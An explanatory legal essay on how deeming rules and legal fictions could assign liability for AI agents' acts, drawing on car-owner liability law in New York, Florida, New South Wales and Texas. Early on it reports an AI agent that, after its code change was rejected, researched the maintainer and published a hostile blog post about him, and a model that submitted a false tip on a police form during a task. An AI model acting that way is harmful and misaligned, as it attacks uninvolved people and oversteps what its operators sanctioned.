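# Deeming rules and legal fictions that assign liability for what AI agents do

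## What a deeming rule is, and why AI agents prompt one

A deeming rule is a legal provision that treats something as true for a stated purpose, whether or not it is true. The untrue or unproved statement it adopts, such as "the owner was driving", is a legal fiction. Lawmakers have long used such rules to collect taxes, to bring a dispute before a convenient court and to make somebody pay for an injury. A new use is for AI agents, which are software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying or driving, without a person approving each one. An agent can hurt people through acts that nobody chose, and the victims cannot sue software. A deeming rule solves this by attribution, which means treating the act as that of a particular person or firm, the designated party, whatever actually happened.

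Early in 2026 an agent working under the name MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, turned it down. The agent researched Shambaugh, wrote about 1,100 words attacking him and published them on its blog. Some days later its operator came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh quotes in a post, archived by the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator said they had set the agent up as a "social experiment" in fixing scientific software, had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went up, and supervised mostly through replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that there was no agent at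 all, only a person posing as one.

Responsibility for such an act might fall on the developer, which builds an AI model or system, or the deployer, which uses it for its own purposes. Sometimes one firm is both. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and the model filled in a Philadelphia police form to indicate that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic, a large company with a known address, was both developer and deployer, and the damage was slight. In Shambaugh's case, he had a real grievance against an anonymous operator, who had switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

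### Where ordinary liability runs out

Negligence is the usual starting point. The victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have taken, and so caused the harm. The agent cannot be the defendant because it is not a legal person. It has no duty to breach, and the law recognises no state of mind in it, so the victim has to sue the people around it. A claim against Rathbun's operator seems plausible, because the operator let the agent run on a personality file that included the line "Don't stand down" and kept it running for six days after the attack. But a claim would fail against a deployer who had tested the agent, restricted its accounts and watched its logs, even if the agent published the attack anyway, because that deployer was careful.

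Injury to reputation falls mainly under defamation law, where much depends on who published the words. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, addressed this question in a July 2026 legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement does not bind courts, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects judges to consider it. The Taskforce's view is that a person publishes an AI's words by participating in the publication or authorising it. This is more likely if the person read the output before release, or deployed the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. Rathbun's operator read nothing in advance and had no evident business, although the instruction to blog frequently might count as authorisation. Under this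 test, an operator who checks every draft is more likely to count as a publisher than one who never looks, which is a problem for anyone who wants people to supervise their agents.

Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, even if the first person was not at fault. The standard case is an employer's liability for an employee. Vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer who is personally liable, and the Taskforce concludes that software cannot be one. In England, therefore, nobody is vicariously liable for an AI, although a firm may be vicariously liable for an employee who carelessly misuses one. The law firm Baker McKenzie, however, argued in 2026 that American rules making a principal answerable for acts within an agent's authority point towards liability for the company behind the software, though it conceded that few American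 statutes or decisions mention AI agents. English law has a partial substitute for vicarious liability in the non-delegable duty, which its holder still owes after giving the job to someone else. A hospital owes its patients such a duty, and the Taskforce thinks the hospital would probably be liable if an AI injured them, even if it had used the AI with care.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays if the victim proves the harm and its cause, however careful the defendant was. Courts and legislatures reserve it for particular hazards, such as dangerous animals, and an AI agent that writes blog posts fits none of the familiar categories. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a scheme by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard that sorts AI systems roughly as medieval English law sorted canines. Low-risk systems with a clear owner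 are Pomeranians and dangerous systems with an owner are pit bulls, and the owner is responsible for both. Foxes are low-risk systems that nobody in particular controls. Wolves are dangerous systems with no owner, so a rule about owners, strict or otherwise, does not help their victims.

The remaining candidate is product liability, which usually makes manufacturers strictly liable. The victim must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a program for operating agents, with several firms' models and a personality file that the agent could edit. A court would have to decide which of these was the product and what was wrong with it. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* summarises the Taskforce's statement as saying that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream. Pinsent Masons'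 *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* highlights another point in the statement, that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. The two points are hard to reconcile when somebody else turns a developer's general-purpose model into an agent.

Lawyers disagree about how often harm caused by AI leaves no one liable. Matthew Lavy, who led the Taskforce's drafting team, told the Law Gazette that "in the real world there's a user", whose decision to deploy AI causes the harm in most real examples. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also thinks the problem is overstated. He argues that AI mostly resembles traditional products, that its causation problems resemble those in medical malpractice, and that courts could treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. But the Law Commission, which reviews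 English law, warned in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) of "liability gaps" in which no natural or legal person is liable for what an AI system does. It raised legal personality for AI as a radical option. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds such gaps, especially concerning model developers.

Lavy is probably right about the ordinary case. But identifying a user only gives the claimant somebody to sue, and a claimant in negligence must also show that the user was careless. Even a liable party is little help to the victim if it is bankrupt. It therefore makes sense to use "liability gap" a little more broadly than the Law Commission does, for any case in which a victim has suffered a harm the law normally redresses but no solvent party is legally answerable.

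### How a deeming rule works

The older doctrine of attractive nuisance, which Stern (2017) lists in *The Ethics of Legal Fictions*, shows how a deeming rule works. A child who wanders onto someone's land and gets hurt in a pool or by a machine is a trespasser, to whom the landowner traditionally owed little. The doctrine deems the owner to have invited the child, which makes the owner liable. Nobody believes the owner actually invited the child, but the fiction lets courts apply the existing rules for invited guests.

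A presumption is a conclusion that the law draws until someone proves otherwise. Evidence can therefore defeat a presumption, but it is usually irrelevant to a deeming rule. In the Victorian jurist Henry Maine's account, which Stern reprints, the Roman *fictio* was a false statement by the plaintiff, such as a claim to be a Roman citizen, that the defendant had no right to contest. Some statutes create a presumption even though they use the word "deem", because they deem something to be so only unless the contrary is shown.

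A deeming rule changes the facts to which a court applies a statute's words, whereas a definition changes what the words mean. If an Act defines "vehicle" to include bicycles, a cyclist really does have a vehicle for the purposes of that Act. Plain strict liability involves no fiction either, since the legislature simply makes a tiger's keeper liable for the harm the tiger does. Deeming the keeper to have bitten the victim would reach further, because it might also trigger everything else the law attaches to a person who injures another, perhaps including criminal penalties and exclusions in an insurance policy. California's rule does less than any of these. It bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but doesn't specify who is liable.

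A deeming rule can treat any of five things as true, even if it is not, and each spares the victim from having to prove a different fact. The rules in the table are hypothetical examples of what a legislature might have written for Shambaugh's case.

| What the rule feigns | Applied to the attack on Shambaugh | What he would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The operator wrote and published the post | That the post was defamatory |
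| Fault | The operator took too little care | That the post caused a kind of loss that negligence law covers |
| Authority | The operator had told the agent it could publish | That the agent did publish, and that the post was defamatory |
| Intention | The operator meant to injure him, or knew the claims were false | That the operator published the post or answers for it |
| Who made the product | A firm that sold the agent under its own name built it | That the agent was defective and the defect caused his loss |

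Whether a rule deems fault or authority also matters to the party it designates. Deeming an operator at fault labels it careless even if it was careful. Deeming that it authorized the agent's act avoids that judgment, but may also bind it to whatever else the agent did under the same supposed permission.

### How far courts carry the fiction

When a legislature tells a court to treat something imaginary as real, the court has to decide what else to treat as real. The classic answer comes from the House of Lords' 1952 decision in *East End Dwelling Co Ltd v Finsbury Borough Council*. The judges had to decide whether a hypothetical rebuilt block of flats would have come under the Rent Restriction Acts. Lord Asquith reasoned that anyone who must treat an imaginary state of affairs as real must also treat its inevitable consequences as real, unless some provision forbids this. A court, he said,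 must not let its imagination "boggle" at those consequences. In this case, one of them was freedom from 1939 rent levels.

Taken alone, that would extend a fiction very far. The UK Supreme Court applied a limit in *Fowler v Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2020). Martin Fowler lived in South Africa and dived in British waters, and the court assumed that he did so as an employee. A treaty between the two countries lets Britain tax employees on what they earn there but leaves the profits of self-employed people to the country where they live. British tax law treats the work of certain employed seabed divers as a trade, because such divers commonly paid their own costs and self-employed people can deduct expenses more generously. Fowler argued that if he was a trader for income tax, he was a trader under the treaty too, and Britain could not tax him. A majority of the Court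 of Appeal accepted this argument.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Lord Briggs gave two reasons that bear on any deeming rule. The provision used "employment" and "trade" in their normal senses, so it did not redefine the words on which the treaty depended. Its purpose was to adjust how Britain taxed a diver's income, which was no reason to exempt the diver from British tax. A court should therefore identify the purposes for which the legislature created the fiction and the persons between whom it was meant to apply, and take it no further. It should also avoid unjust, absurd or anomalous results unless clear language requires them. Lord Briggs admitted that the earlier judicial remarks "point in different directions", and he included Lord Asquith's among them.

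Suppose a statute deemed Rathbun's operator to be the author of the post in any claim for damages. Under Lord Asquith's principle, the operator could hardly reply that they had never read it, since authors know what they have written. But under *Fowler*, a prosecutor could not use the same fiction to prove harassment, because compensating victims is a different purpose and the state is a different party. Much would depend on how clearly the legislature stated the fiction's purpose.

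### When a fiction is useful and when it misleads

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known account of legal fictions in essays from 1930. He defined a fiction as either a statement made with at least partial awareness that it is false, or "a false statement recognized as having utility". Stern observes that a fiction is therefore neither a lie nor a mistake. Not every legal abstraction is a fiction. *Recovering legal fictions* suggests that legal personality is better described as "virtual", since people who speak of a company's rights do not think they are saying anything false.

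Fuller compared legal fictions to the working assumptions of physics. The encyclopedia entry *Constitutional Fictions* paraphrases him as treating them as scaffolding that lawyers can take down once it has served its purpose. His example of a misleading fiction is the old maxim that husband and wife are one person in law. Courts did not treat the couple as one, so the maxim misdescribed even the law. Maine worried that a fiction can hide that the law has changed while its wording stays the same. A statutory deeming rule is less open to that objection because the legislature announces the pretence.

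Fuller's warning still applies to AI agents. The fiction that "the operator wrote the post" is harmless as long as everyone understands it as a way to get a victim paid, but it does damage once people treat it as fact and conclude that the operator could have stopped the post, or that nobody else could have. That is how a deeming rule produces misplaced fault, where the designated party could not have prevented the harm at reasonable cost and another party could have.

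For any deeming rule, one has to ask what it pretends is true, whom it designates, for what purpose, whether the designated party can rebut it, and who finally pays. After *Fowler*, the purpose determines how far the rule extends. A rule that the designated party can rebut is really a presumption. The designated party sometimes has recourse, a right to recover what it paid from whoever was actually at fault, but it bears the loss itself if the party at fault is insolvent or cannot be traced.

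## Car owners who answer for accidents they did not cause

Lawmakers faced a version of this problem with cars a century before AI agents. A driver could cause more damage than he could pay for, and the owner, who had the money, was often elsewhere. Several American states made owners liable for the careless driving of people who borrowed or hired their cars. New South Wales, in Australia, later went further by deeming someone to have been careless even in accidents where no one was.

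### The owner answers for the driver

Section 388 of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law makes a vehicle's owner liable for death or injury resulting from the negligence of anyone who drives it with the owner's permission. The permission may be express or implied, and courts presume it unless the owner offers substantial evidence to the contrary. The victim has to prove that the driver was careless and that the defendant owned the car. It doesn't matter how carefully the owner chose the driver. The fiction is modest because someone did drive carelessly, and the law only attributes that carelessness to an owner who was not driving.

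The rule dates from the 1920s. According to the trade magazine WardsAuto, it was aimed at reckless livery drivers, who carried passengers for hire and were too poor to compensate the people they injured. The car's owner had at least one asset, the car itself, and could insure it.

Florida's Supreme Court based liability on the owner's choice of driver. In *Southern Cotton Oil Co v Anderson* (1920) it treated the car as a dangerous instrumentality, a thing so hazardous that its owner answers for how others use it. The lawyer Ira Leesfield quoted the court in *NHTSA Oversight*, a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, as holding that the owner of a car "may not deliver it over to anyone he pleases and not be responsible". In 1947, and again in 1959, the court extended the doctrine to firms that hire out cars.

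Insurance and choice of driver are separate reasons for holding a car's owner liable, and sometimes only one of them applies. Sharon Faulkner owned a small car rental firm in Albany, New York. In 1996 it rented a car to a woman with a valid licence, who agreed that nobody else would drive. The renter lent the car to her son, who took it to New York City and hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The car came back undamaged, and Faulkner learned of the accident only when the pedestrian sued her firm more than a year later. Faulkner tells the story in a letter attached to testimony in *NHTSA Oversight* by James (2010), then president of the Truck Renting and Leasing Association.

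Faulkner never met the son, and her contract already forbade him to drive, so making her firm liable could hardly have improved its choice of drivers. The fault was misplaced, because the son could have avoided the accident by driving properly, while the firm could not have prevented it at a reasonable cost. Insurance is still a reason to hold rental firms liable, since they can spread the cost of accidents over their customers, but only if they can buy enough cover. James testified that some firms could not find affordable insurance against these claims.

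The attribution can also hurt an owner who sues. Suppose a borrower and a stranger both drive carelessly and wreck the borrowed car, and the owner sues the stranger. Courts once reduced or barred the owner's claim because of the borrower's carelessness. *Imputed Contrib Neg and Vicarious Liability of Vehicle Owner* (2018), a guide by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, says courts have generally abandoned this rule where the owner would not be vicariously liable for the borrower. In *Continental Auto Lease Corp v Campbell* (1967), New York's highest court refused to apply section 388 against a suing owner because the section existed to give injured people a solvent defendant. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Fowler*, where it limited a legal fiction to the purpose it was created for.

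Florida limited its rule by capping what owners pay. The American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns for limits on lawsuits, summarises the 1999 law in *Vicarious Liability*. An owner's liability for bodily injury is capped at $100,000 per person and $300,000 per incident, with another $50,000 for property damage. If the driver has little or no insurance, the owner may owe up to $500,000 more, but only for economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages. If an uninsured driver causes someone $2 million in such losses, that person could therefore collect about $600,000 from the owner. The caps do not protect the owners of commercial vehicles in ordinary business use.

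### Congress frees the rental firms

In August 2005 Congress overrode these state laws for businesses that rent or lease out vehicles. The Graves Amendment, sponsored by Representative Sam Graves of Missouri, bars states from holding such a business liable merely because it owns the vehicle. The protection applies only if the business was not itself negligent, so a firm that rents a car to an obviously drunk customer remains liable. States may still require minimum insurance, under an exception quoted in the trade magazine Auto Rental News.

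The industry argued that a lessor cannot control where or how a customer drives. James described the case of four British sailors who rented a car from Alamo in Fort Lauderdale in 1991. The driver fell asleep and the car ended up in a canal, killing him and two passengers and seriously injuring the fourth man. A jury ordered Alamo to pay $7.7 million, although nobody had alleged that the firm was negligent, only that it owned the car. In another case, an arbitrator applied New York law to a car rented in New Jersey and awarded $3.75 million, even though the driver was not on the rental agreement. Firms could not avoid this liability by staying out of New York and Florida, because customers drove there from other states.

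Leesfield, who wanted Congress to repeal the amendment, answered that visitors to Florida could rent a car, maim somebody and fly home, leaving hospitals and public programmes such as Medicaid to pay for the injuries. He argued that rental firms had every opportunity to check a customer's insurance and driving record but checked only the credit card. That argument supports liability for careless renting, which the amendment preserved, better than liability for every accident.

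A badly injured person can still sue the driver and claim on whatever insurance the vehicle carries, but that may cover only a small part of the loss. Neither Leesfield's statement that victims now had "no recourse whatsoever" nor James's that no rented vehicle was uninsured makes this clear. WardsAuto describes a crash in which the driver of a leased car killed the parents of a baby. The baby's guardians collected $1.3 million from the driver's insurance and then won a $28 million verdict against JP Morgan Chase, which had financed the lease. A blameless lessor would owe none of that $28 million under the Graves Amendment.

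The amendment does not protect a private person who lends a car to a friend. In New York that person is still liable for the friend's negligence, while a company with thousands of cars and a professional insurance department usually is not. This difference is hard to explain if owners are held liable because they can insure. The industry's complaint that unlimited liability was destroying its business explains it better.

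There is some evidence for that complaint. Car dealers estimated that New York's law had cut the number of vehicles leased in the state each year by 36% and was costing consumers more than $130 million a year (Insurance Journal, 2004). The industry said 20 manufacturers had stopped leasing there (Insurance Journal, 2005). The trade magazine F&I and Showroom put the fall in leasing at 75% after General Motors pulled out. After the amendment passed, General Motors and Chrysler planned to resume leasing at once and Ford in September. The companies supplied these numbers while lobbying, and the two estimates of the decline do not match. But the carmakers' quick return suggests that the law had driven them away.

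The effect on premiums is less clear. Peter Vroom, who led the truck-leasing association before James, said in Insurance Journal's *Federal Law Drives Away Vicarious Liability for Auto Rental Firms* (2005) that provision for serious injuries could make up to 25% of insurance costs. He did not show how much of this customers later got back. A federal appeals court upheld the amendment in 2008, reasoning only that somebody bears the cost of owner liability, most likely rental firms' customers, owners and creditors.

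None of these figures concerns accidents, and neither James nor Leesfield compared crashes before and after 2005 for the senators. The nearest evidence is about drivers, not owners. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia's *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* (2003) covers the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states adopted no-fault laws, which limit when an injured person can sue a driver. Because states that change their laws may differ in other ways, the study used instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating the effect of a change from the circumstances that led to it. It found that the reduction in liability raised traffic deaths by about 6%.

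This suggests that people drive more carefully when they may have to pay for an accident. But we can infer little from it about the effects of the Graves Amendment, which did not change drivers' liability. An owner can affect safety only indirectly, by choosing customers, maintaining cars and setting prices. Owner liability is therefore much easier to justify as a way of getting victims paid than as a way of preventing crashes.

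The amendment also gave trucking companies a reason to reorganise, and many put their trucks in one company and their operations in another so that the first could count as a lessor. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that one court refused to protect Great River, which had only leased a truck to the trucking firm Millis, because the two companies were affiliates. Taxi fleets also rely on the amendment, and their trade defended it in *Financial Sustainability of the Taxi Industry Depends on the Graves Amendment* (Chauffeur Driven, April 2026). Owners of hired cars are now among those who escape New York's rule, although the state wrote it with hired cars in mind.

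### New South Wales deems fault where there was none

In December 2003 an elderly driver in Sydney had an unexpected medical episode and crashed into a childcare centre. The car trapped Sophie Delezio, who was two and a half, and burned on top of her. A driver who falls ill without warning is not negligent, and compulsory vehicle injury insurance covered only injuries caused by an owner's or driver's fault. An owner-liability rule like New York's would not have helped either, because there was no negligence to attribute to the owner.

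New South Wales responded with the *Motor Accidents Compensation Amendment Act 2006*, which took effect that October. The legislature kept the requirement of fault and used a legal fiction to satisfy it, rather than rewriting the insurance to cover accidents without fault. The rule is now section 5.2 of the Motor Accident Injuries Act 2017 (reproduced on AustLII). If a no-fault accident involves an insured vehicle, the section deems any resulting death or injury "to have been caused by the fault of the owner or driver". If it involves several insured vehicles, the owner or driver of each is deemed to be at fault. The fiction applies only "for the purposes of and in connection with any claim for damages", not to every legal consequence that bad driving might have.

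A no-fault accident, which the 2006 Act called a blameless one, is one not caused by the fault of any owner or driver of a vehicle involved, or of anyone else. Proving that nobody was at fault would be difficult, so the Act treated the claimant's allegation that the accident was blameless as evidence of that until somebody produced evidence to the contrary. If nobody rebuts this presumption, the deeming rule applies. It designates the owner or driver as the liable party, but the insurer pays, and motorists in general fund the insurer through their premiums.

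Under the 2006 Act, a person who paid because of deemed fault could also seek to recover the money from anyone whose fault had actually caused the injury. This seems inconsistent with the definition of a blameless accident, which excludes accidents that somebody caused by fault. The recourse makes more sense for children under 16, because they have a separate right to medical, rehabilitation, care and funeral costs even if a third party or the child was at fault, unless the child was committing a serious offence.

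The fiction helps drivers much less. A driver whose own act or omission caused the accident cannot rely on it, even if the act was involuntary, did not amount to fault and was not the main cause. Damages also fall if the injured person was careless, so courts had to work out how to compare that carelessness with the conduct of a driver who had done nothing wrong.

### A careless pedestrian and a blameless driver

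In June 2008 a 14-year-old girl got off a school bus at Ebenezer, outside Sydney, walked behind it and darted into the path of an oncoming car. The driver had slowed to 40 km/h and could not see her behind the bus. She suffered a traumatic brain injury. The deciding question in her case, *Axiak v Ingram* (2012), was whether this was a blameless accident, since she had caused it herself.

The trial judge decided that the accident was not blameless, because "any other person" included the pedestrian herself. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, as Mondaq's *Blameless Pedestrian Darts Out* (2012) explains. The Act defined fault as negligence or any other tort, and a tort is a wrong to somebody else. A pedestrian who steps out without looking fails to protect herself, but she owes an approaching driver no duty to avoid being hit. Her carelessness was therefore not "fault" under the Act,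 which deemed the driver's fault to have caused her injury.

The second problem was how much to deduct. A court normally compares how blameworthy each side was and how much each contributed to the harm. When the driver is blameless, this comparison always puts the whole responsibility on the claimant, and the trial judge would have reduced the girl's damages by 100%. The Court of Appeal abandoned the comparison and asked only how far she had fallen short of the care one could expect from a 14-year-old who was keen to get home. It deducted 50%. The deduction applied to her future loss of earnings and her non-economic loss, because a separate public scheme was paying for her treatment and care.

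The High Court refused permission for a further appeal in March 2013, according to Mondaq's *High Court Special Leave Application*. Lawyers for insurers complained that the ruling had created a no-fault scheme for every pedestrian, which Parliament had not evidently intended. The ruling also gave insurers a strange incentive to prove that their own customers drove carelessly. This can sometimes save them money, because an ordinary comparison of fault may cut the pedestrian's damages by more than the *Axiak* test would. In a later case, described in NSW Compensation Lawyers' *Pedestrian sues driver blameless motor accident*, an appeal court applied the *Axiak* test to a pedestrian who had retreated from the middle of the road into a car pulling out, and reduced the deduction from 100% to 80%.

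### Injured drivers with nobody to sue

The fiction worked less well for injured drivers. In August 2011 a man was riding a friend's motorcycle at about 90 km/h on a mostly unsealed road between Hungerford and Bourke when he hit a large kangaroo and injured his shoulder. He sued the friend, as the bike's owner, and the trial judge found for the rider. According to *Blameless accident expanded* (Jones, 2015), the judge reasoned that seeing a kangaroo by the road without reacting to it had not caused the accident, so the exclusion for drivers did not apply.

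The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in *Whitfield v Melenewycz* (2016). According to NSW Compensation Lawyers' *Who's to blame for personal injury in a blameless accident?* (2016), the judges held that merely owning the motorcycle was not enough. The Act deemed the owner at fault "in the use or operation of the vehicle", and the friend who owned it had not been using or operating it. Even with fault deemed, there still had to be a connection between the owner and the accident. The rider could not rely on his own deemed fault either, because he could not sue himself.

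In *Galluzzo v JJ Richards* (2018), a truck driver sued his employer, which owned the truck, after he left the road during work and ended up in a paddock. He blamed a deflated tyre, dropped his negligence claim, and relied only on the blameless-accident rule. The District Court judge found that the tyre had gone down only after the truck left the road, and that the driver had failed to steer round a bend at a safe speed. The employer had only permitted or required him to drive the truck, which did not link it causally to the accident.

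D'Alessandri (2018), in *Do not deem me at fault; I only employ the driver*, thought a stronger case might be decided differently, because an earlier decision suggests that giving an employee directions can count as using or operating a vehicle. Under the New South Wales ruling, even ordering someone to drive did not make the owner liable to the driver, whereas in New York permitting someone to drive is enough to make the owner liable to a stranger whom the driver injures.

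The 2017 Act softened this by adding statutory benefits, which cover lost income, treatment and care without requiring the claimant to prove anyone's fault. Lump-sum damages remain a separate claim. A person who was wholly or mostly to blame for the accident originally lost the benefits after 26 weeks, and now loses them after 52. Section 5.2 deems the driver at fault in a no-fault accident, so if that fiction applied to benefits as well, a driver who had done nothing wrong could lose them under this rule.

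In *AAI Limited v Singh* (2019), Singh's truck rolled over on a corner because of an insecure load, and the dispute concerned his benefits after 26 weeks (Gumbert, 2021, *Judicial Review of Personal Injury Commission Determinations*). According to McCabes' *Statutory Benefits Liability Ready Reckoner*, the judge held that the rule making an insurer liable for benefits does not deem any driver to be at fault. He also said, though the decision did not depend on it, that section 5.2 could not be used to find a driver mostly at fault in a benefits claim. Benefits therefore continue for a driver who crashes after a bee sting but stop for one who speeds into a tree.

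The Court of Appeal had earlier extended the same fiction to claims between insurers. In *State of New South Wales v Wenham* (2016), it allowed a workers' compensation insurer to recover its payments from a driver in a blameless accident. Ferguson (2017), in *No more passing the buck*, notes that such recovery did not require an actual wrongdoer. The workers' compensation insurer had already paid the victim, so the fiction only moved the cost from work insurance to motor insurance.

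Treating benefits and damages separately leads to some odd results. In 2021 a cyclist at Jamberoo rode past a Give Way sign into the path of a bus whose driver had done nothing wrong. The Personal Injury Commission, the tribunal that decides these disputes, ended his benefits at 52 weeks because the accident was mostly his fault. It also awarded him damages, reduced by 75%, because under *Axiak* the accident still counted as no-fault despite his carelessness, and the bus driver was deemed to be at fault. Hunt (2025), in *Same but different?*, observes that the reverse can happen to a driver alone on the road, who may keep the benefits after a momentary lapse but has nobody to sue for damages.

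An owner who drives their own car is in the weakest position. In *QBE v Lay* (2023), a tree fell on a man's car while he was driving it. Because he owned the car, any deemed fault would have been his own. Moray & Agnew's *QBE (Insurance) Australia Pty Ltd v Lay and 2 others* reports that the judge called a damages claim in such circumstances futile. This also affected his income, because insurers must continue weekly payments beyond two years for some people with a pending damages claim, and a claim that could not succeed did not count as pending.

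The tribunal applied the exclusion for drivers most broadly in *Mousawi*, published on 31 October 2025. Mousawi's Tarago was travelling at about 45 km/h through a Sydney suburb when a bird struck the windscreen. Mousawi turned the wheel to the left, and the car hit a row of parked vehicles. Those vehicles were unregistered and uninsured, so Mousawi claimed against the Nominal Defendant, the public body that stands in as insurer for uninsured vehicles. The tribunal found that the parked vehicles were no longer in use, because their owner had parked them properly at least two weeks earlier. The deeming rule did not help Mousawi because turning the wheel was an act that contributed to the accident, even if anyone might have done the same.

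Hunt (2025) defends this outcome in *Bird strike* by arguing that Parliament wanted to protect people like Sophie Delezio, not the drivers of the vehicles that hurt them. That explains why an exclusion exists, but not why it has to cover a driver who reacts to a bird and hurts only themselves. In *Axiak*, a pedestrian who ran into the road could recover half her damages, while Mousawi recovered nothing after instinctively turning the wheel. The legislature closed the gap for bystanders by deeming someone at fault, and drivers were left out because the person deemed at fault was usually the driver.

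### Insurance for a car that drives itself

These rulings all assume that somebody was driving. In *Motor accident injury insurance and automated vehicles* (2019), Australia's National Transport Commission, which proposes national transport reforms, considered vehicles with an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving while engaged. It found that people injured by a vehicle driving itself might not get the same compensation as people injured by a human driver, or any at all.

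One obstacle was that many state schemes cover injuries that arise from "the driving of" a vehicle, and it was unclear whether a machine could drive in that sense. Another was that some schemes pay only if an insured person was to blame, but software cannot be negligent and the person in the car may have done nothing. The schemes were also designed for human error, whereas automated vehicles would more often crash because of defective software, sensors or communications. Victims not covered by motor insurance would have to sue in negligence, contract or consumer law. Australia's consumer regulator advised the Commission that having to bring an individual court case would deter many injured people.

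The New South Wales fiction would fill only part of this gap. Suppose a driverless car hits an adult pedestrian because its developer carelessly released bad software. Because the developer is at fault, this is not a no-fault accident, and section 5.2 does not deem the owner to be at fault. A stronger case against the developer therefore weakens the pedestrian's claim for damages against the car's insurer.

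If nobody was careless, the fiction could apply, but the insurer might cite *Whitfield* and argue that an owner who was at home was not using or operating the car. A court might well limit that case to riders and drivers who sue the owner of the vehicle they were in. The pedestrian would have a better chance of recovering through statutory benefits, provided the crash counted as a motor accident.

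The Commission considered six options, from no change to a separate insurance scheme for automated vehicles. Almost everyone it consulted wanted the existing schemes to cover injuries that happen while an automated driving system is engaged. The victim would claim in the usual way, and the insurer would pursue whoever was responsible. The Insurance Commission of Western Australia, the main dissenter, objected that motor insurance had never been meant to cover manufacturers' negligence. Other critics warned that ordinary motorists would subsidise defective products, because proving what caused such a crash would be slow and expensive. The carmakers' association thought it reasonable for the public to bear part of the cost, since the public would benefit from the technology.

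The Commission accepted that costs might shift unfairly and made effective recourse a precondition of the reform. It also wanted insurers to have access to the vehicle's data, because they would struggle to prove who was at fault without it. Planned safety rules would help by requiring the company behind each driving system to keep a corporate presence in Australia and carry insurance. The insurer Allianz proposed that a person in the driver's seat should keep a legal duty to take over when reasonable. The Commission rejected this because ministers had already decided that the system is in control once it is engaged. American states have their own rules on who is in control.

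Transport ministers approved the approach in August 2019. A review of insurers' recovery rights was due by November that year, and legislation by late 2021. In June 2024 the Insurance Council of Australia (2024) was still asking governments to ensure that motor injury insurance covered crashes with an automated driving system engaged. *The future of driving in Australia*, by the law firm Barry Nilsson, quotes a government consultation paper from the same year, which acknowledged that "more work will be required" from the states on both cover and recovery.

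Australia's federal government is still developing its Automated Vehicle Safety Law. According to the Department of Infrastructure's *Automated vehicles*, the law will make a certified corporation responsible for the safety of each driving system for as long as it is on the road. Australian law currently bans automated vehicles from public roads except in trials, which has given the states time to settle the insurance question before many people depend on the answer.

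## American states that name an operator for driverless cars

American traffic laws impose duties on a "driver" or "operator", so a state that allows cars with nobody at the wheel has to decide who or what counts as one. More than two dozen states have rules for deploying such cars, according to *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), a survey of state laws by IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers. Texas, Florida and Tennessee all treat the automated driving system itself as the driver or operator. Their statutes are similar but differ on which legal questions the rule settles and who gets the traffic ticket.

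### Texas moves from the owner to the machine

Texas's first rule, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2205*, took effect in September 2017. It treated the owner of an automated driving system as the car's operator when the system was engaged, "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and motor vehicle laws, whether or not the owner was in the car. It also treated the system itself as licensed to drive.

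The word "solely" kept this fiction out of claims for damages. American courts often treat the breach of a traffic law as negligence in itself. Without "solely", an injured person could have argued that the owner of a car that ran a red light had legally run it and so owed damages. Ownership of the "system" was less clear, because a car's buyer owns its sensors but usually has only a licence to use its software. The Act took its definition of "owner" from the state's vehicle registration law, which suggests that the term meant the car's owner and not the developer.

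In 2025 the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* replaced the rule that treated the owner, even when absent, as the operator "solely" for assessing compliance with traffic law. The automated driving system, when engaged, now "is the operator of the vehicle, including for purposes of assessing compliance" with traffic law. Because "including" replaced "solely", traffic law is now only one example of where the rule applies, and it could also apply to claims for damages.

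It is unclear how broadly "including" applies. A Texas court might look to the rule's purpose, as the UK Supreme Court did in *Fowler*. But the sponsor's statement of purpose, printed in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), would not help much, because it doesn't mention driverless cars. It deals only with another clause in the same Act, on whether safety equipment can turn independent truckers into employees.

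Software cannot pay a fine, so under the 2025 Act police issue the citation to the vehicle's owner. If the vehicle runs under a state authorization, which a business needs to carry people or goods without a human driver, the citation goes to the authorization holder instead. This citation rule covers only vehicles that can drive themselves without a human to fall back on, but the clause that makes the system the operator also covers cars whose systems may need a person to take over on request. If one of those cars speeds while its system is engaged, the software is the operator, and the Act does not specify who receives the citation.

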